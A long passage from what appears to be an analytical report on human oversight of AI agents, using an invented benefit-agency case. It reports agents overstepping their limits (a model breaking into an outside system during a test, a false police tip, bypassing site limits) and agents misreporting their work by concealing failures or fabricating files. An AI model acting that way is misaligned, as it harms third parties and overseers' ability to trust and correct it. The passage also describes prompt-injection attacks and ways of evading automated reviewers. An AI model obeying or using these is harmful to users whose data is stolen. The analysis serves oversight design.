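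The hypothetical agency would have had to test its caseworkers on planted errors before it bought the agent. If they had rejected only 15 of 50 planted wrongful suspensions when spending 90 seconds on each file, the agency could not have cited their approval as a safeguard. It would have had to give them more time, improve the agent or abandon the project. The public would also have seen the test result.

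This demands more than the AI Act, which does not require deployers to show the public how many errors their reviewers catch. But small agencies may lack the staff to run a convincing experiment, and a council could approve a bad system because few people read the report. Results may also change once reviewers get bored or the software company updates the agent, so one approval before launch is not enough.

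The proposal does not make reviewers better. But it works even if Green is wrong about them, because an agency with good reviewers can prove that they are good. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger than his third premise alone would make it.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Some people defend human review on grounds other than accuracy. Reuben Binns (2020), whom Green cites, argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. A claimant may also feel degraded if nobody at the agency has to listen to her or give her reasons. On this view, a hearing can be worth having even if it corrects errors no better than chance.

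This argument supports giving the claimant a chance to speak to someone, but it does little to justify the caseworker's 90-second approval, which she does not know about and cannot take part in. An appeal would serve her dignity better, but Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, many of whom do not know their rights or cannot afford to wait. A phone call before the payment stops would meet his objection and respect her dignity. It would also give the agency information it lacks, which could make its decision more accurate.

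Others accept that overseers are unreliable and want to design oversight with that in mind. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), borrows from democratic theory. Constitutions guard against unwise or dishonest officials by limiting their terms, requiring them to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions. Laux suggests similar safeguards for AI overseers, such as making them justify their decisions, appointing them for limited periods and having them decide collectively.

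In practice, the agency might send some approved suspensions to a second caseworker who does not know what the first one decided. But both caseworkers may make the same mistake, as two people checking a face match may. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Laux co-wrote, therefore adds a safeguard in which people set limits before the system acts, including conditions under which it must stop and ask. For example, if the agent may not propose a suspension when the reported wages never reached the claimant's bank account, the claimant's protection in that situation does not depend on how alert the caseworker is.

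Laux and Green both want institutions to stop assuming that a person who seems competent is a safeguard, and both would reject what the invented agency does now. Laux would keep the overseer and add checks, while Green would include an overseer only if evidence supports it. An agency could combine the two approaches.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of effective oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the system can do better together than either would alone. The third, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is the most demanding and becomes harder to achieve as systems improve.

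Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to gain when people outperformed the AI and lose when the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, the kind of work oversight laws mostly cover.

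*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from the same year in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Half of the doctors had access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by the others. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who had access to it made little use of its advantage.

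The model was GPT-4, which is now far out of date. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that researchers often find language models diagnose as well as doctors, and sometimes better. These comparisons mostly use written cases, where somebody has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Still, the range of decisions in which a reviewer lowers accuracy is probably growing.

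Reviewer A in the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors and overrides about 1% of correct proposals, does more harm than good once the agent is rarely wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, a review breaks even when

share of proposals that are wrong × share of errors caught = share of proposals that are right × share of correct proposals overridden.

For reviewer A, the break-even point comes when about 1.7% of the proposals are wrong. It is lower where a wrongful suspension is much worse than a wrongful payment, and higher if the reviewer gets worse at spotting errors as they become rarer, as the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment did.

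Someone still has to establish that the system is better. Diagnoses can often be checked against a biopsy or the later course of the disease, but there is no comparable way to check whether a claimant was hiding income. Unless officials decide a sample of claims from scratch, the agency cannot tell whether the agent is accurate or its caseworkers have just stopped questioning it. This is another reason to preserve the skill of deciding cases unaided.

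The case for having a person approve *every* decision is weaker. In an hour, a caseworker can approve 40 suspensions at 90 seconds each, or make six ten-minute phone calls to claimants before their payments stop. If the agent already weighs the records better than the caseworker does, the six calls are probably more useful, because a claimant may know something that isn't in any of the four data sources. But the agent would then decide the other 34 suspensions alone, and in the EU the agency would need a law that authorises this.

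## Reviewing an agent that acts in many steps

The caseworker in the invented case reviews one proposal, but the agent took many steps to prepare it. The agent opened four data sources, matched records to the claimant, compared figures and wrote a summary. The wrong wages came in with one of the first records and the later steps used them, so the mistake looks like a finding in the finished proposal.

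### Why checking every step breaks down

Suppose the agent takes 30 steps to prepare each proposal. A caseworker who clears 40 proposals an hour for six hours a day clears 240, which took the agent 7,200 steps to prepare. Checking each step for ten seconds would take 20 hours, so the agency would need more than three caseworkers to review the same 240 proposals in a day. If the agent took 300 steps per proposal, it would need about 33.

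People also give agents longer tasks than they used to. In May 2026, more than 70% of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour.

Even a reviewer with unlimited time could approve each step and miss the harm. Suppose the benefit agent writes to a claimant at the address on file and asks for payslips within seven days. Nobody replies, so the agent records a failure to cooperate and proposes a suspension. Each step is ordinary, but the claimant moved house last month and never got the letter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the dilemma for reviewers. If they approve every small action, there is little point in using an agent, but if they look only at overall patterns, they may not see the harm until after it has happened.

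Showing the reviewer less does not solve this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a caseworker would be right to approve a plan to "compare reported wages with declared income", but the plan does not show that the wages belong to someone else.

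Reviewers often depend on the agent's own account of its work, but to find out what it did, they need records that it did not write. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by replacing sources they could not reach with others or by fabricating files. They also cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

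### Before, during or after

A person can review an agent's action before it happens, watch the agent while it runs, or examine its work afterwards. Only review beforehand can prevent an irreversible mistake. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that should need human approval. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and reviewers get tired if they have to give it too often.

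Watching an agent during a run suits long tasks with reversible steps. If the benefit agent is sorting 5,000 files into categories, an official who notices after 200 that it is misreading a form can stop it and restore the old categories. But watching is little use against a fast mistake. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The longest stretches last more than 45 minutes, and few people can watch a screen attentively for that long when almost nothing goes wrong.

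Reviewing actions afterwards is the cheapest option and the best for finding patterns, such as a sudden jump in undeclared wages from one data source. It suits actions the agency can fully undo, as long as someone reviews them before they cause harm.

Whether an action is reversible depends on its effect on people. The agency can lift a suspension with one click, but it should still treat the suspension as irreversible and review it beforehand.

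Holding one action for approval does not have to stop the whole agent. The software can track how steps depend on each other and pause only those that need the held action. If the benefit agent proposes a suspension, the letter announcing it has to wait for approval, but the agent can still ask the employer to confirm the wages and carry on with other claimants.

The facts may change while an action waits. Suppose the payroll feed corrects the wages at noon, but the caseworker approves the suspension at three using the old figures. The software should check again just before it stops the payment. If the records behind the proposal have changed, or the claimant, amount or date no longer matches what the caseworker saw, the approval should lapse and the file should go back to the caseworker.

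### Choosing which actions need approval

If an agency required approval only for irreversible actions, its reviewers might have a manageable workload. Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, about 58 of the 7,200 steps behind a caseworker's daily proposals would need approval. The share at a benefit agency could be very different, since nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the actions, and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

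Organisations can also require human review when the amount at stake exceeds a threshold. Suppose a ten-minute review costs €5, 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Each review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 errors on average, so it pays for itself if a typical error costs more than 5 ÷ 0.012, or about €420. This estimate ignores correct payments that reviewers wrongly block. The threshold should apply to the total as well as to single payments. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for payments above €100 could make 50 payments of €90 without review.

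The amount of money involved is a poor guide to which actions need approval when the person who bears the loss didn't set the limit. A benefit of €90 a week is trivial to the agency but may be most of what the claimant lives on. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, rather than on how its developers built it. By that reasoning, the agency should require human approval whenever an action takes something away from a claimant, however small the sum.

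The invented agency could combine these criteria as follows.

| Action by the benefit agent | Can the agency undo it? | Effect on the claimant | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a payroll record | Nothing to undo | None by itself | Afterwards, by sample |
| Adding a note to the file | Yes | Small, unless someone relies on it | Afterwards, by sample |
| Asking the claimant for payslips | No | Small, if the address is right | Automatic address check, then by sample |
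| Suspending a payment | Only in its own records | Severe | Before, by a caseworker |
| Deleting an uploaded document | No | Possibly severe | Forbidden to the agent |

A fixed table cannot cover every case, so the AEPD also recommends a human check when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its task. For processes that greatly affect people's rights, it suggests considering a second reviewer.

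### The "rule of 2"

The AEPD's guidance also gives a simple test for when an agent needs human oversight. Under its "rule of 2", a person should supervise any agent that handles uncontrolled information, has access to sensitive data and acts automatically, all at the same time. Any two of these are acceptable if the organisation rules out the third.

The rule began as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Language models cannot reliably tell these instructions from their user's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

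Four months later, Meta turned Willison's warning into a design rule, partly inspired by a similarly named policy for the Chromium web browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the property of outside communication to include changing anything in another system. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it cannot see private mail, or if a person has to check each message before it is sent. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the AEPD then applied this engineering rule to data protection in February 2026.

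The invented benefit agent reads documents that claimants upload, which could contain hidden instructions. It also reads bank records. If it could suspend payments by itself, it would have all three properties, so the rule requires something like the caseworker's approval. But the agency's own rule covers only suspensions. If the agent also sends letters or edits files unsupervised, it breaks Meta's version of the rule, because both actions change something outside the agent. To satisfy the rule, the agency could stop the agent from reading uploaded documents and have a separate program copy a few figures from them into fixed fields. Removing the agent's access to bank records would also work, but would make it much worse at its job.

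None of this would have caught the wrong wages. They came from a public body's payroll feed, which the agency would naturally trust, and no attack was involved. Meta states that its rule is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes or a user who blindly confirms a warning. The AEPD's version comes closer because it asks for guarantees that the agent's information is sound if the agent uses sensitive data and acts automatically. The AEPD separately notes that information used to decide about people may need to be complete, consistent and up to date. A feed that attaches wages to the wrong person does not meet that standard.

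The rule of 2 can also be too lenient. Discussing Meta's version in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that never sees a bank record could still suspend someone's benefit because of a forged letter. The rule is therefore more useful for spotting dangerous designs than for proving that a design is safe.

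### How people supervise agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most research on human oversight concerns conventional AI. Much of the data on agents comes from companies that sell coding agents, and these companies benefit if customers let the agents work undisturbed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Most of the single-action requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, and some users may reject a plan just because they would have done the job differently. But the difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial question than about each in a long series of small ones.

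Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The stakes stayed the same throughout the session, so they do not explain why the testers did worse as it went on. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

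People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

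This is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. They may attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic's model classified 32% of the interruptions as giving missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Code is also unusually easy to check because a programmer can run it, whereas a caseworker cannot test a suspension in the same way.

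Frequent approval requests can make people less safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode without technical limits or write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with "python", which allows an agent to do almost anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

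### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that tiredness is only part of the problem. They say people who rely on agents lose track of what the agents are doing, in addition to losing skills as Bainbridge warned. Agent products make this worse because users must do their own job while supervising the agent through a rapid stream of text that is hard to take in.

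They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without reading it properly. If the developer trains the agent to treat that approval as success, the agent will produce more such plans. Users will then find it even easier to approve without thinking, and the training data will get worse again.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that long sessions wear people out, but rest might reverse this. A lasting loss of skill is harder to establish, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but neither measures how many of an agent's errors an overseer catches. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge by calling it "potential".

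Their remedies are sensible even if the damage turns out to be temporary. Developers should deliberately slow reviewers down, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's, or by asking them at a high-stakes moment what evidence would change their mind. Agents should also finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so the reviewer can judge related actions together. Software can check in advance whatever does not need human judgement.

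Organisations that use agents should schedule breaks, share long tasks between several people and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They should not let someone approve an agent's work if that person benefits from its approval, or set output targets that penalise staff for reading carefully. At the benefit agency, this would mean dropping the target of 40 cases an hour.

Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to measure how well oversight is working. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may have stopped paying attention. Organisations can test this directly by planting errors, and a reviewer who misses one may need a break or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that a measure stops being reliable once people start targeting it. They recommend combining several remedies because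 none is sufficient alone, but they do not test the remedies together.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. Anthropic's data on interruptions suggests that users adapt somewhat, though perhaps only in fields where mistakes are easy to see.

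Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a better screen does not help a reviewer who is exhausted or does not understand the work. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary. Agents trained to please their reviewers will learn from whatever the reviewers fail to notice.

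### Replacing approvals with limits and automated checks

Companies that make coding agents have responded to the same fatigue by asking people less often. They use technical permissions to limit what the agent can reach, and a second AI system checks actions that go beyond those limits. OpenAI calls the permitted area a sandbox, which determines where Codex can write and whether it can use the network.

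Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. In four cases the agent then found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once.

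The best evidence for automated checks is the experiment in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Both missed 110 commands, about one in ten.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

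Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It thinks such rules would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that lawmakers should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its figures show that requiring someone to click to approve each action is a weak safeguard.

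Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval does not work. He is less convinced by the replacement, since it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test. This looks like routine setup, but the download tool secretly steals data. Willison would rather keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm. This approach is sounder because an agent cannot leak a file it cannot reach, even if nobody recognises the attack.

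The system built by Trębacz and colleagues caught about 90% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but they do not consider it a guarantee of security. An agent that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, which the automated reviewer does not monitor.

Automated checks of this kind would not have helped the claimant in the invented case. They mostly test whether an action is destructive or goes beyond what the user wanted. The agency wanted the agent to find people with undeclared wages, so a proposal to suspend one of them would look proper. A useful check would have to compare the payroll feed with the bank feed, and someone who knows how payroll records go wrong would have to think of that first.

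People therefore still have a lot to decide. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that a person set the agent's limits in advance, inspect what it did afterwards, and then revise the limits. This can go wrong at each stage. The agency might forget to require a match with the bank records, or its software might implement the requirement incorrectly. The agent might not follow the requirement, and an inspector might not notice.

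This approach still requires some approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and losing a benefit is at least as serious as such a change for the person who depends on it. Without the caseworkers' approval, the suspensions would also fall under the limits on automated decisions, and the agency would still have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties.

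The agency could reasonably let its agent read records and write notes without approval, so that caseworkers have more time to review suspensions. It should take even more care over the agent's rules, because a bad matching rule can harm everyone it applies to, while a wrongly approved suspension harms one claimant. Before a rule takes effect, the official who wrote it should test it on a few hundred old cases whose outcomes the agency already knows.

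## Tracing an agent's action to its data, instructions and people

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes wrongly propose to stop a payment, and then somebody has to find out why. In the invented case, the agency's file contains the caseworker's approval but does not show that the wages belonged to someone else, or that the fraud score relied on the same payroll record. To find that out, an investigator needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data or instruction came from and what happened to it on the way.

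### Errors that arise between data sources

When an agent combines several data sources, every record can be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

The agent first has to work out which records belong to the same person. A matching rule that links the wrong person once in 10,000 checks sounds excellent, but an agency that checks 500,000 claimants every month would get 50 wrong links a month. The payroll record is right about the worker and the agency's file is right about the claimant, so neither organisation finds a mistake when it checks its own data. (In the invented case the payroll feed itself made the wrong link, which at least leaves the error in one place.)

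Data sources also go out of date at different speeds. Suppose a claimant loses her job on the 3rd and applies for a benefit on the 5th, but the payroll feed lists her as employed until its next monthly update. An agent that compares her application with the feed on the 10th finds a contradiction, even though she told the truth and her employer reported on time.

Other errors come from using data for a purpose it wasn't collected for. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took people's annual incomes from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights to check their benefit claims. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half seemed to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight, even though the tax figures were accurate. People designed Robodebt's simple software to do this, but an agent that chooses its own steps could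 make the same mistake without anyone planning it.

A data source can also contain text that the agent takes as an instruction. The "rule of 2" is meant to guard against attackers who plant such text, but the same thing can happen by accident. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter in which her employer asks her to disregard all earlier payslips. The request is addressed to her, but the agent may follow it and stop counting the payslips. If the log lists only the agent's actions, it will look as if the agency told the agent to do this.

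### One error counted twice

The agent in the invented case treated the payroll record and the fraud score as independent signs of hidden income. Suppose that 2% of claimants hide income, and that each sign is ten times as common among them as among honest claimants. Two per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, and each independent sign multiplies the odds by 10:

2/98 × 10 × 10 = 200/98, which is a probability of 200/298, or about 67%.

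If the second sign only repeats the first, the odds should rise just once:

2/98 × 10 = 20/98, which is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 claimants. In this version, each sign appears in half of the claimants who hide income and 5% of honest claimants.

| | Hiding income | Honest | Share hiding income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
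| One sign | 100 | 490 | 17% |
| Two independent signs | 50 | about 25 | 67% |
| Two signs from one payroll record | 100 | 490 | 17% |

An agent that proposes a suspension whenever the probability is above 50% would do so for all 590 people in the last row. It would calculate that about a third of those suspensions were mistaken, but five out of six would be.

The vendor's score probably also uses some other facts, so the second sign may add some evidence. If it multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 10, the probability is 38%. But the agency can choose the right multiplier only if it knows what goes into the score, and vendors often keep that secret, as SCHUFA did with its weights.

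The bank feed is a separate source, so it can give the agency more evidence. Suppose one in five claimants who hide wages have them paid into another account, while the 490 honest claimants all have someone else's wages on their record and so never received them. If the wages are missing from a claimant's account, the odds that the claimant is hiding wages fall to a fifth of what they were, and the probability drops from 17% to about 4%.

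The agency could prevent some double counting by labelling each figure with the records it came from. If the payroll entry and the fraud score carried the same label, a simple program could warn the agent's designers, or the caseworker, that the two overlap. The vendor would have to supply the label, but could do so without revealing its formula.

### What an outsider needs to reconstruct an action

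A tribunal or auditor cannot rely on running the agent again to learn why it proposed a suspension, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. They need records that the surrounding software made at the time, not the agent's own account. The table uses invented details for the benefit case.

| What the record should contain | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
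| Source and version of each input | The claimant's payroll record at 9:02 on 4 May | A later correction hides the error |
| The instruction and who gave it | "Look for undeclared wages", from the head of payments | Text in an uploaded letter looks like an order from the agency |
| The permission used | Read bank records and propose suspensions | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its authority |
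| The tool call | The query to the payroll feed and the reply | The agent's summary is the only account of what it found |
| What the approver saw | The summary without the bank records, for 90 seconds | The caseworker seems to have approved data they never saw |
| The effect | The payment stopped on 5 May | The agency cannot find and repay everyone affected |

People can easily forget to record which version of each input an agent used. If the payroll body corrects the wages on Tuesday, an auditor who looks on Friday will see the correct wages but no apparent reason for the suspension.

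To save space, the agency could store a hash of each record instead of a copy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the record, and changing even one digit of the record changes the hash. An auditor can use the hash to check that an old copy matches the record the agent read, but nobody can rebuild the record from it, so someone still has to keep a copy.

### What the AI Act's logging duties cover

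Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the provider and deployer monitor how it works.

The article specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification. That log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. The Act gives no such list for a benefit agent, so the agent's provider could argue that a log of proposals, errors and approvals is enough, even if that log leaves out the version of the payroll record and what the caseworker saw. The draft standard that covers oversight and logging may be more specific.

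Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Six months can be too short. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a case from January in which one of its models had broken into a real outside system during a test. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the record. A claimant who challenges an old suspension could also find that the logs have been deleted.

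The logging duties also do not cover everyone who contributed to the error. The score's vendor may have to keep logs if its scoring model is itself a high-risk system. But the public body that runs the payroll feed is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, and these articles do not require it to keep a copy of the wrong record.

### Who authorised the agent

Organisations often let several programs use one shared account. The log then shows that "benefits system" opened a bank record, which could mean any agent or employee with the password. A delegation credential is more precise. It is a digitally signed permission that states who authorised whom, for what and until when. At the invented agency, it could work like this:

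1. The agency registers the agent and gives it a secret key. The agent's software signs each request with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
2. The head of payments signs a credential that allows this agent to read the payroll and bank records of claimants under review, and to propose suspensions, until 30 June.
3. The agent sends the credential with each request. The software that runs the payroll feed checks the signature, the permitted use and the expiry date, and whether the agency has cancelled the credential. It then answers and logs the request.
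4. If the agent passes some of the work to a second agent, it issues a narrower credential, such as permission to read one claimant's payroll record within the next ten minutes. The second agent cannot receive more authority than the first one has.

An investigator can follow the credentials back from the second agent to the first and then to the head of payments, a sequence called the delegation chain.

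Some of the technology already exists in OAuth, a widely used system that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, without learning their password. Its 2020 standard for exchanging access tokens allows a token to list the series of parties that have acted for a person. But a service deciding whether to grant access must ignore all but the latest party, so the earlier names are more useful for investigating an action afterwards than for restricting the agent at the time.

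A valid credential shows only that the agent had permission to act, not why it acted. The agent was authorized to propose suspending the claimant's payment, and it would have been authorized even if a sentence in an uploaded letter had prompted the proposal.

### When an agent calls another organisation's agent

Suppose the payroll body replaces its feed with an agent that answers questions. The agency's agent asks it whether the claimant has undeclared wages. The payroll agent finds two people with similar names and asks a third agent, which belongs to a payroll software firm, to tell them apart. The third agent picks the wrong person, and the payroll agent answers "yes".

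The delegation chain breaks at the first of these calls, because the payroll agent works under the payroll body's authority. It can read whatever that body allows, and the limits set by the head of payments do not apply to it. The records are also split among the three organisations. The agency has a question and a one-word answer. The payroll body has a log of the two records its agent opened, perhaps with no note of which claimant the question was about. Only the software firm has a record of the wrong match, and the agency may not know that the firm took part.

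Joining the logs would require every request to include the same case number, and every answer to include a signature and a list of its sources. The three organisations would also have to agree on how long to keep their logs and who may inspect them. Two public bodies could settle this in a contract, but agreement gets harder with each firm that either brings in.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The deploying organisation holds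 fewer of the controls at each successive tier.

If the agency splits its own agent into four modules, it can require all of them to write to one log. It needs the payroll body's agreement to see the log of that body's agent, and it may have no access to the log of an employer's customer service agent that its own agent contacts on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say that standards for agent identity are still missing. The tiers do not repair the delegation chain, but they give the agency a reason to ask whose logs it could obtain before it connects its agent to another. If the payroll body will not share its agent's log, the agency might do better to keep the old feed, which at least returns a record that a caseworker can read.

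### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), people at Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for witnesses.

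Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact details fields empty.

The police first learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so it apparently did not mislead an investigation. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits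 During Internal Tests* (2026), it has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

This action should have been easy to trace. One company had developed the model and was running it, no other organisation's agent was involved, and the police website had kept the tip. But the website had no way to detect that an AI agent had written it, and there was no injured person who might have complained. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and any time it then took to notify the police.

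Anthropic's earlier search for break-ins shows how hard it can be to find one bad action in a company's logs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the scan missed a set in which its models also had internet access. After discovering the January case in that set, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full-time would need about 85 years to read them at a minute each. The wider search found no other cases as serious as the break-ins, but that doesn't rule out milder ones like the tip.

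OpenAI has a similar problem. It is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to work out everything its agents did, according to a caption in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

If the agent had presented a signed credential, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July. But a form designed for people does not require one, and an agent that fills it in looks like any other visitor. The website could require proof of identity from everyone, but that would put off witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

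### The case for compulsory provenance

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can properly assign responsibility for what agents do without detailed records of how each component contributed. An agent's components may each pass a safety check and still cause harm in combination, for example when an agent applies a bad matching rule to an accurate payroll database. Ordinary logs cover single components, so each company can cite its own clean record and blame another. People also tend to read these logs only after the harm has happened.

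Hu and colleagues think companies will not solve this voluntarily. Testing how components behave together benefits everyone in the market, but the company that does it bears the cost, so each company's cheapest choice is to do nothing. They therefore think regulation can close the gap only if it specifies what evidence companies must produce before they can take part in the market.

They also want the records to be useful while the agent is still running. In preliminary experiments, they built monitors that read an agent's log as it works and estimate how likely the task is to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of test tasks. In one set of website tasks, the estimated risk of failure was about 86% when the agent returned to the homepage early on, and about 4% when it ran a search that suited its task.

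These results show that logs can give early warning of a failed task. They are weaker evidence about responsibility, because a monitor can predict a failure without identifying who caused it. Hu and colleagues attribute one warning to the developer of a search tool and another to the operator of the platform, based on their own judgement of what each should have done. Such a monitor might also have missed the error in the invented case, where the agent appeared to do its task well.

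Compulsory records would cost money, and the cost would burden small companies most. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds back the adoption of agents more than lack of speed does. They cite research on self-driving cars in which cities that put safety and transparency first adopted the cars faster. This answers the concern that compulsory records would slow adoption, but it does not resolve the cost to small companies.

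Storing the logs costs little. The agent takes 7,200 steps a day for each of the invented agency's 25 caseworkers, or 180,000 in total. At 20 kilobytes a step, that is 3.6 gigabytes a day, or about 650 gigabytes over 180 days, which costs roughly €15 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Most of the expense would come from connecting old databases, labelling their contents and paying people to investigate what the logs record.

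Privacy is a harder objection, and Hu and colleagues do not discuss it. A full record of the benefit agent's work would contain copies of claimants' bank statements and uploaded documents, some of them about illness or debt. This would create a second place where thieves could steal the information or officials could look through it without good reason. Timing every review would also add to the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

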